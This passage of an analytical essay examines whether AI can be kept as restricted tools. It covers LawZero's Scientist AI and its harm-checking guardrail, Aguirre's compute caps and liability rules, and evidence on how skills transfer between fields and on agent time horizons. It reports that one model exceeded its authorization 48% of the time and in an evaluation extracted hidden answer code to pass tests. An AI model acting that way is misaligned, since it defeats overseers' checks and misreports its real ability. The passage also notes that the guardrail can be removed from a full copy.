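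The design has since become more detailed. Its main component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability. A second component, the Explainer, suggests other statements that would help settle the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each of them is. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

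probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody has measured *R* or *C*. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many false predictions that fit together, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training favors such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but the proof does not establish them, and it leaves out harm from honest mistakes. If correct, they would show that the restriction is real at first, but not how long it would last.

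### From a predictor to an agent, with or without a guardrail

Bengio and his colleagues would first use Scientist AI to check other systems. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause certain kinds of harm, and ordinary software blocks it if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, and argues that such a check should work alongside independent verification and other controls on the whole system.

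The Predictor's own answers go through the same check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives it a 55% chance of working. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, compares that with the chance of harm if it doesn't answer, and withholds the figure. The 2026 paper compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer, the answer would raise the odds from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42 times. The system withholds the answer if this factor is above a set limit.

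Such a guardrail could save lives, but it would probably not prolong the restricted stage. Its purpose is to let people deploy agents safely, so the better it works, the less reason people have to do without agents. The 2025 proposal also lists helping to build superintelligent AI more safely as one of Scientist AI's three main uses. In 2005 Bostrom suggested that a careful owner could ask an oracle how to make the next steps safer, and Scientist AI is largely a plan for doing that.

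The Predictor would also be easy to build into an agent. The owner of the shop whose website had stopped accepting payments could use a program that has an ordinary language model suggest 20 commands, asks the Predictor for the chance that each would get payments working within the hour, runs the one most likely to work, and repeats. As with the shop's oracle, the goal would be in the program around the Predictor.

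Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge this in their 2026 paper, which states that the guarantees "do not preclude" using the Predictor in an agentic system. They answer that the agency would then be in explicit code, where people can inspect it and a guardrail can check each action, rather than hidden in the Predictor. This is an advantage for a responsible operator, who can keep the Predictor on its own servers and let outsiders use only the guarded version. But because the guardrail is a separate check, anyone with a complete copy of the system could leave it out. The paper sets aside deliberate misuse and the safety of agents people build on the Predictor.

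The proposal does not challenge the premise that the know-how carries over, since an accurate model of the world is probably the most valuable thing anyone could give an agent. It does weaken the motive for converting the system into an agent for scientific research. Bengio and his colleagues argue that a system that predicts well can also design good experiments, so scientific discovery would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. But a trading firm or an army that cannot wait for a person to respond would still have much the same reason to convert the system.

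### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Scientist AI was still mostly a plan. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the organization developing it had about 40 people in July and had not decided on an eventual product. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, though one executive thought it might eventually build a completely new model to rival ChatGPT.

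The hardest part of the design may be contextualization, which requires sorting an enormous amount of text into facts and claims with few mistakes. The 2026 paper lists what this process must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its formal results on accuracy describe what happens as data and computing grow without limit, and the paper leaves open the empirical question of whether the method will work in fields where most of the evidence consists of people's statements.

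LawZero has also run experiments, but the one most prominent on its research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not whether Scientist AI works. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model that can detect such changes might be able to tell when somebody is training it.

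Money and computing power are now less of an obstacle. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

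Until then, nobody can say how much the restrictions reduce Scientist AI's ability. If it predicts as well as the best ordinary models, many customers might prefer it for medicine or research. If it lags a year or two behind, it may still be useful as a guardrail, but few people will choose it in place of those models. Companies already sell general agents, so Scientist AI can no longer come before them and can only compete with them or supervise them.

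### Keeping three properties apart

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, relies more on law than on design. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth), and intelligence (competence at intellectual tasks). He thinks the danger comes from a system having all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He would allow and encourage what he calls tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three at that level.

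A self-driving car falls short of full general intelligence because it lacks generality, a general oracle because it lacks autonomy, and a program that predicts protein structures because it lacks both. Aguirre expects such tools, alone or in combination, to deliver most of what people want from AI, including faster science and better medicine.

Aguirre does not think the restricted stage would last if governments did nothing. In March 2025 he wrote that serious disagreement was now about how many months or years AGI would take on the present course, and that AI as good as human researchers at AI research would probably set off a runaway. He accepts that the know-how is nearly there, that companies and states badly want AGI, and that the last steps could be quick, but he disputes the premise that somebody will have the means to build it.

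He would rely mainly on a hard legal limit on the computing used to train a system and to run it, and companies would have to measure and report their use. Only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, so he thinks governments could verify the limits through the supply chain and build some of the enforcement into the chips themselves. In 2012 a commenter thought that building an agent, unlike building an atomic bomb, would take only knowledge. That difference largely disappears if the most capable AI continues to need industrial-scale infrastructure.

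The limit on running systems would also slow research feedback. A company that can run only 1,000 automated researchers at a time gets much less research done than one that can run a million. But better software would weaken both caps. If efficiency doubles every year, then after five years a developer could stay within a fixed training cap and still build a system that would have needed 32 times the permitted computing at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps, and companies that had built their business around the old ones would resist.

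Liability is meant to change developers' incentives. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system causes even if they were not careless. A safe harbor would shield developers of more limited systems from that liability. Suppose converting a tool into an agent would earn a company an extra $50 million a year but carry a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster. Under strict liability, the conversion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, so the company keeps the tool. But if the company has only $2 billion to pay with, its expected cost falls to $20 million a year, and conversion looks profitable again. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but no insurer could cover the worst outcomes, which is a good reason to have caps as well.

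One objection is that governments may never agree to any of this. Aguirre answers that they have restricted nuclear weapons and the bioengineering of humans, and that they could start with reporting and liability at home while negotiating the rest. He says political and social will is missing, and expects it to come, if it comes in time, from people realizing what is happening. That is more a hope than an answer to the objection, though members of the US Congress have since introduced bills to regulate frontier AI.

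### A concession about general tools

Aguirre himself concedes the more serious difficulty, which is that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His three properties are not equally hard to add. Autonomy is much easier to add than generality, since a reliable general oracle may only need to be run in a loop to become autonomous.

The caps do not help much here, because writing a loop uses almost no computing. A limit on running systems would restrict the number and speed of agents, but any limit high enough to allow a useful oracle could also allow a single agent working at an ordinary pace. Liability helps more, since the person who adds the loop can be held liable. It works best against established companies with something to lose, and badly against a hobbyist with a downloaded model.

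Aguirre's plan contains a partial answer. Regulators would sort systems into tiers, and developers in the highest tier would have to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before building it and again before releasing it. Regulators could require the guarantee to cover what other people might turn the system into. A general oracle whose weights anyone can download would then probably fail, while one that a company runs on closely guarded servers might pass.

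But a regulator who judges systems by what they could easily become will have to treat most highly capable general oracles as agents already. Those oracles would lose their safe harbor, and so would many of the general tools that Aguirre hopes will transform science and education. Only tools that lack either intelligence or breadth would clearly keep it. Of these, only the narrow ones could be superhuman at anything, and they would be safe from quick conversion only if training in one field had not also made them capable in others.

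## Whether ability in one field brings ability in others

A system trained only to design drugs might also write decent software. If this kind of transfer is common, training a system in one field restricts its abilities less than it seems to. If it is rare, developers can keep improving narrow systems for decades without getting much closer to AGI. People who expect the restricted stage to be short often treat each new superhuman specialist as a step towards a general system, while those who picture AI as a growing collection of services, as Drexler did, see it as another service.

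### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, became far better than people at an important task but stayed narrow. In 2020 its second version predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory measurements. The third version, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. By then its predictions covered a good part of structural biology, but it still could not plan an experiment or manage a laboratory's budget.

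AlphaFold 2's design explains most of this. It takes in a protein's sequence of amino acids, along with similar sequences from other species, and outputs the position of each atom. Nobody can ask it about contract law because it has no way to take in the question or express an answer. It also learned mainly from a public archive of measured structures, which contains nothing about contracts. To make it answer legal questions, its developers would have to replace the inputs, the outputs and the training data, which would amount to building a different system.

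Some of the engineering did carry over. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, which was also central to the language models that developers were building at the time. A general agent can also run AlphaFold as a biologist would, and so gain its ability without learning to predict structures itself. But neither the shared mechanism nor an agent's use of AlphaFold widens the range of tasks AlphaFold can do.

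### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is harder to interpret because its method was so simple. Unlike the original AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, it started with only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a long argument with Hanson about how suddenly AI's capabilities might increase. He understood Hanson to believe that AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts from many companies, so no single laboratory could get far ahead in several fields at once. But one laboratory had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified its design, and produced a stronger player. If other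 fields worked the same way, the need for human expertise would not slow a good learning system for long.

Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer scientists have had simple, general tools with superhuman results for decades. Programs sort lists and fit lines to data much better than people do, but these tools never brought anyone close to AGI. The important question is how many such tools AGI needs, and finding one more is little evidence of the total.

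Later that year DeepMind applied almost the same algorithm to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The method was general, but DeepMind used it to train a separate, narrow network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

Google DeepMind later applied the AlphaZero algorithm to mathematics. Its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines the algorithm with a language model and writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and Lean gave AlphaProof an equally clear test of success. But the team also had to translate about a million problems into formal language, for which it used a version of Gemini, Google's general model.

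Yudkowsky was right that a strong learner may need little human knowledge in a field with perfect feedback. But AlphaProof got its problems from a model that had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Hanson's caution about whether self-play alone leads to broad ability has held up better.

### General models that overtook specialists

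In competitive programming, contestants solve difficult puzzles by writing short programs, which a computer tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a system tailored to these contests with a later model that was not tailored to them. To build the tailored system, o1-ioi, OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed strategy. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, scored the groups, and submitted programs from the best ones.

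The later model, o3, had no such strategy for contests. On simulated contests from the website Codeforces, the ratings were as follows:

| System | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier general model | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, further training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI also entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem, near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so it could already write good solutions but often failed to select them when limited to 50 submissions. On the same problems, o3 later scored 396 with 50 submissions. It had learned to check its own work, for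 example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution.

This kind of checking is useful well beyond contests, and o3 also beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on a set of real software repairs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because OpenAI used much more computing to train o3 than o1. Also, o1-ioi was a general model with extra practice and a hand-made procedure, not a narrow system like AlphaFold, so the result mainly shows that a better-trained model can replace the procedure.

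Specialization has continued since. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and a procedure for the 2026 informatics olympiad. The developers, who also started from language models, chose both by testing on the 2025 problems.

In Olympiad mathematics, a general model overtook specialized systems even faster. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, on that year's Olympiad problems. After people translated the problems into formal language by hand, the two systems solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary language, solved five, and scored 35 points within the 4.5 hours that students get,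 according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

Its developers had trained that version further on theorem-proving, given it a collection of good solutions, and added hints about olympiad problems to its instructions, so it differed from the product that anyone could use. Both of the 2024 specialists contained components based on Gemini. The contest was therefore between two ways of building on a general model, and the one that kept more of the model's breadth won. Two months later, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold-medal level in the world finals for university programming teams. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved a problem no human team had solved.

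By 2026 the mathematics olympiad had become too easy to separate general models from specialized ones. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that the lightest of three related models from a Chinese social media company scored 42 out of 42. An investor then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and to one from Axiom Math, a startup that specializes in mathematics. All four got full marks in this unofficial test, according to *Наздогнав людей*, from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). A specialized model might still be cheaper or better at harder problems, but these scores can't show whether it is.

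Programming contests and mathematics olympiads both set short, self-contained problems with clear standards for a correct solution, so success at both is weak evidence of broad ability.

### The case that specialists should win

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AI research is wrong to aim for generality. They say people are not general either, because evolution shaped them for a narrow range of tasks. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can beat him.

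They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A system that spends limited energy on a few tasks should therefore beat one that spreads the same energy over many. They find the same pattern in nature and markets, where competitors well suited to local conditions displace those that are merely adequate everywhere.

The theorem is correct, but it covers every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern. The problems people care about overlap a great deal. Law, medicine and engineering all require reading, arithmetic and some sense of cause and effect, so practice in one is of some use in the others.

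The argument from energy depends on both systems having the same budget, and they usually don't. Suppose a firm that reviews contracts can afford $5 million to train a specialist model. A general model that serves 1,000 industries, each able to spend that much, can cost $5 billion. Even if only 1% of its training helps with contracts, that is $50 million of useful training, ten times the specialist's budget. The firm can then spend its $5 million adapting the general model.

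A specialist keeps its advantage in fields that share little with others, such as predicting protein structures or playing chess. But Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important, not a set of fixed specialists. If that system learned quickly enough, it would soon amount to AGI.

### Learning one skill without the others

Companies choose their products for many reasons, so comparing products cannot settle whether breadth was necessary. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this directly with very small neural networks and artificial tasks. Each network received a row of 64 random ones and zeros and had to work out whether the number of ones at certain positions was odd or even. Four easy tasks each used their own four positions, and one hard task used all 16. A few extra digits indicated which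 task to do, but the network had to learn which positions to use.

When trained on all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples, but none of the 40 had learned it after two billion examples of the hard task alone.

The hard task is difficult because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of them still does no better than chance. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose the four positions in an easy task, and a network that has mastered the easy tasks can solve the hard one by combining the answers to four easy ones.

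If real skills fit together like this, a developer who wants an excellent system in one field may have to train it in several. But the other tasks in this experiment were exactly the parts of the hard task. An AI legal adviser may need arithmetic to calculate damages, but that doesn't give its developer a reason to teach it Go. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

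The researchers also tried to make narrow systems by cutting parts out of broad ones. They trained networks on two unrelated hard skills, then removed the units that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep. In many networks, a little further training brought back some of the unwanted skill because the same units had served both. Adding a training penalty that shrank unneeded connections worked better, and the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill afterward.

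Researchers tried to remove everything from a language model except its ability to predict Python code. The model had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Cutting it down and retraining it took less data than training a small model from scratch. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the skill was spread throughout the model. The researchers did not measure what else the smaller model could do, so nobody knows how narrow it was.

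### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 language models trained to reason, mostly about mathematics. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over better than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

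Because those models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues then trained copies of a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated detailed solutions from a larger model. Another tried the problems itself and received a reward for each correct answer. Their scores, in percent, included these:

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
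|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Training by imitation made the model much worse at following instructions. Training by reinforcement preserved that ability and improved programming, although it included no programming problems. Huan and colleagues found that the reinforcement model's average relative gain on tests of other kinds of reasoning was about 80% of its average relative gain in mathematics.

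Most of that figure comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold. Without it, the ratio falls to about 15%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated much of the experiment with the same starting model and Huan's mathematics problems. Their trained model also scored about 66% in planning, but they measured the untrained model at 54.3%, compared with 10.7% in the original experiment. They therefore found a gain of about 12 points, while the original found about 55.

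Large gains from a very low starting score are somewhat suspect, because an untrained model can often produce the right answer but fail to put it where the marking program checks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model whose score on MATH500 rose from 13% to 55% after imitation training on other problems, partly because it had learned the expected format. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, which is better evidence that a skill carried over.

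Cheng and colleagues also found losses that Huan and colleagues had not. In their version, reinforcement on mathematics lowered the Qwen model's score for following instructions from 66.2% to 59.6%. The same training changed many other abilities in opposite directions in Qwen and in Gemma, a Google model of similar size. Qwen improved at planning and advanced science but got worse at using software tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Training in one field can change a model's abilities in others, but a developer could not have predicted from the mathematics scores which ones would improve.

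Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained each copy of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, then tested every copy in all four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the start and end of training.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41 → 66 | 11 → 20 | 21 → 30 | 2 → 6 |
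| Science | 42 → 63 | 10 → 37 | 22 → 26 | 2 → 4 |
| Logic | 36 → 61 | 8 → 22 | 21 → 98 | 3 → 6 |
| Puzzles | 40 → 58 | 11 → 29 | 20 → 33 | 2 → 29 |

Almost any training improved performance in mathematics, but only training on logic made a copy good at logic problems. These problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and a person who had just learned advanced mathematics would probably find them easier. The science results are less impressive than they look. The test offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%, and two of the four copies finished below that. They may have learned little beyond how to present an answer.

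Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training included a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles, so practice of any kind drew out its mathematical ability. Cheng and colleagues have evidence that points the same way. They let their Qwen model attempt each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, up to 1,024 times. Training on mathematics raised its success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%. Training had mostly made it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

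BoxNet, a test the untrained model almost always failed, was an exception. After training, the share of problems the model solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. The researchers also compared solution methods on 240 questions. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from 16 answers by the untrained model, though a larger sample might have included some of those approaches.

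Other work finds modest benefits outside the training field. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that training a model on mathematics by reinforcement preserved its other skills better than training by imitation, but improved them only slightly. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that learned to find and use information while doing mathematics gained about two percentage points on two tests outside mathematics. Models that practised with a fixed set of material did not get this benefit, and they scored lower on one of those tests than they had before training. Transfer may depend more on the habits a system practises than on the subject.

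### Leaving a subject out

Developers can also remove a subject from a language model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with dangerous parts of biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The filtered models knew little about the missing subject and did about as well as ordinary models on everything else. Further training restored the knowledge much more slowly than in models trained merely to withhold it. But the filtered models could still use information on the subject if the question included it.

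Filtering therefore works for facts that few other subjects depend on. The model can still read, calculate and follow an argument, so a user can give it a textbook and have it apply those abilities to the missing subject. A developer who filtered out enough training data to remove those abilities would also make the model useless for its intended work.

### Built narrow or limited afterwards

A hospital might buy two programs that only predict protein structures. One is AlphaFold, and the other is a general agent that runs AlphaFold in the background and has instructions to refuse every other request. The hospital's staff might not notice any difference. But AlphaFold's developers would have to design and train something new to make it review a contract, while the agent's owner would only have to delete the instructions.

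The first program is narrow because its makers built it for one kind of data. The second is a broad system that someone later chose to limit, much as an oracle's owner chooses to leave out the execution step.

Many specialist systems fall into the second group even though they are worse at other things. Huan's imitation model lost much of its ability to follow instructions, but the researchers still had the model they started from. Anyone who cuts a language model down to a Python specialist must likewise start with the whole model. Michaud and colleagues observe that developers now usually make specialists by adapting general models. Whatever it can do itself, such a specialist is strong evidence for the premise that most of the know-how for a general system already exists. AlphaFold provides almost no evidence for this.

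A regulator who wants to know how long a product will stay narrow should therefore ask what its developer started from. Testing the product alone may miss abilities that a little retraining would restore, as in the networks that Michaud and colleagues cut down. The product may also fail a test because the answer format is unfamiliar, even if it has the knowledge being tested.

Someone might still be able to build a system from the beginning for one large field, such as programming, that matches the best general models in that field. If a general model is mostly a collection of separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to build only the useful ones. But the strongest specialist may have to be nearly general if one underlying ability accounts for most of a general model's performance. Michaud and colleagues raise both possibilities without deciding between them.

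The experiments on mathematics cannot distinguish between them, because every model had read a vast range of text before the narrow training began. They measure what happens when a broad system practises one subject, not whether a system that knew only that subject would become broad. The Qwen and Gemma models were also small, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the tests mostly had answers that a computer could mark. A direct test would train two large models with the same amount of computing, one on a single field and the other on everything, and then compare them in that field. The test would be most informative if the field were AI research, since a specialist there could help build a general system. But a company that can sell a general model has little commercial reason to pay for a specialist one.

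## Whether restrictions on AI systems have held, 2020 to 2026

The companies with the best AI sold general models, so between 2020 and 2026 they mostly restricted what a model could do and who could use it. The dates of both kinds of restriction are fairly well documented.

### From text to action

OpenAI opened access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. GPT-3 could only continue a piece of text, so it could describe how to delete a file but could not delete one. Within weeks, someone connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it work by itself. This was the main loop that Tallinn had asked Karnofsky about nine years earlier, but GPT-3 made too many mistakes to do much with it.

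ChatGPT produced only text when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use services such as flight booking. A week later, 16 days after GPT-4 became available, a developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that used GPT-4 to split a goal into smaller tasks, carried out the commands GPT-4 generated and fed back the results.

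A plug-in worked only with a service whose owner had built a connection for it. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could read screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard, so it could in principle use almost any program that people use, without a special connection. Google released a similar prototype, Project Mariner, that December, and OpenAI released one called Operator in January 2025. By 2026 computer use was an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of that year's leading models, lists filling in forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software among the jobs the model can do.

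| Model | Available from | Early use as an agent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Connected to a command line | A few weeks |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Plug-ins, 23 March 2023 | 16 weeks |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Auto-GPT, 30 March 2023 | 16 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised version | 22 October 2024 | Computer use, the same day | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Computer use, at release | None |

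The last two intervals are zero because the developers had trained the models to use computers before releasing them, so the public never had these models as pure tools.

Some limits on action remained. Operator asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. Karnofsky had expected people to drop such checks one at a time as they came to trust a system, and OpenAI now advertises better behaviour as a reason to delegate more. OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its authorization when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

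These dates are strong evidence that adding a loop is quick. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have stopped it, because hardly anyone tried. OpenAI designed the plug-ins itself and sold access to GPT-4 to people building programs like Auto-GPT. If Anyone Builds It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. No law required a person to approve each action, the way aviation law requires two pilots. The record therefore shows how long a limit on action lasts when companies want to remove it and are free to do so, but not whether a binding rule would have failed.

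### When the agents began to work

Auto-GPT attracted much attention in spring 2023, but it often repeated itself or lost track of its goal. Determining when agents first worked requires a measure of how much an agent can do. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time.

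METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. METR then connects a model to a scaffold, runs it six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

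chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. According to figures in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR estimated that it would succeed 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. These two numbers imply that *b* is about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 23% of ten-hour tasks.

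The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually takes much less time than a person. The table combines figures from several versions of METR's test, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (50% success) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
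| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

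Auto-GPT's five-minute horizon explains most of its trouble, since people gave it errands that would have taken them an afternoon. Agents that could complete about half of the hour-long tasks they were given arrived in early 2025. So it took 16 days to turn GPT-4 into an agent, and about two more years before agents were much use for hour-long jobs. We would expect this delay from the earlier calculation about compounding errors. People who only needed five-minute jobs done could have started using agents in 2023.

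GPT-5's failures clustered on particular tasks, as in the earlier example of easy and hard jobs. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How far to trust the measure

The recent figures are less certain than the early ones because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks.

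The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error about as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92.

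A tenfold increase on this scale may be harder to achieve at some points than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If he is right, the rise from GPT-4's five minutes to half an hour was less impressive than it looked, and progress since then has been more impressive by comparison.

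When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. In judging when agents became useful, these runs should count as failures, because a customer who wants working software gains nothing from a program that only passes the test.

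The largest uncertainty is how well METR's results apply to ordinary work. Its tasks have complete instructions and results that a computer can score, whereas an employee often has to know what a colleague agreed with a client last month. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, and has found that agents do worse when a task is messier or when people judge the result as a whole.

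*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's performance on their internal work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimated the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete with 80% success, at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The company data implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are shorter by factors of 133 and 177. Naam derived the benchmark figure from an index of general ability, so METR did not measure it directly, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but these problems would have to be enormous to account for a hundredfold difference.

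A smaller test gave a similar impression. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of general ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's new tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

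People still check a lot of AI's work, but often because the agents are not good enough to work alone. Such checks differ from restrictions on a capable system, so their continued use is weak evidence about whether companies would keep checking an agent that rarely needed it.

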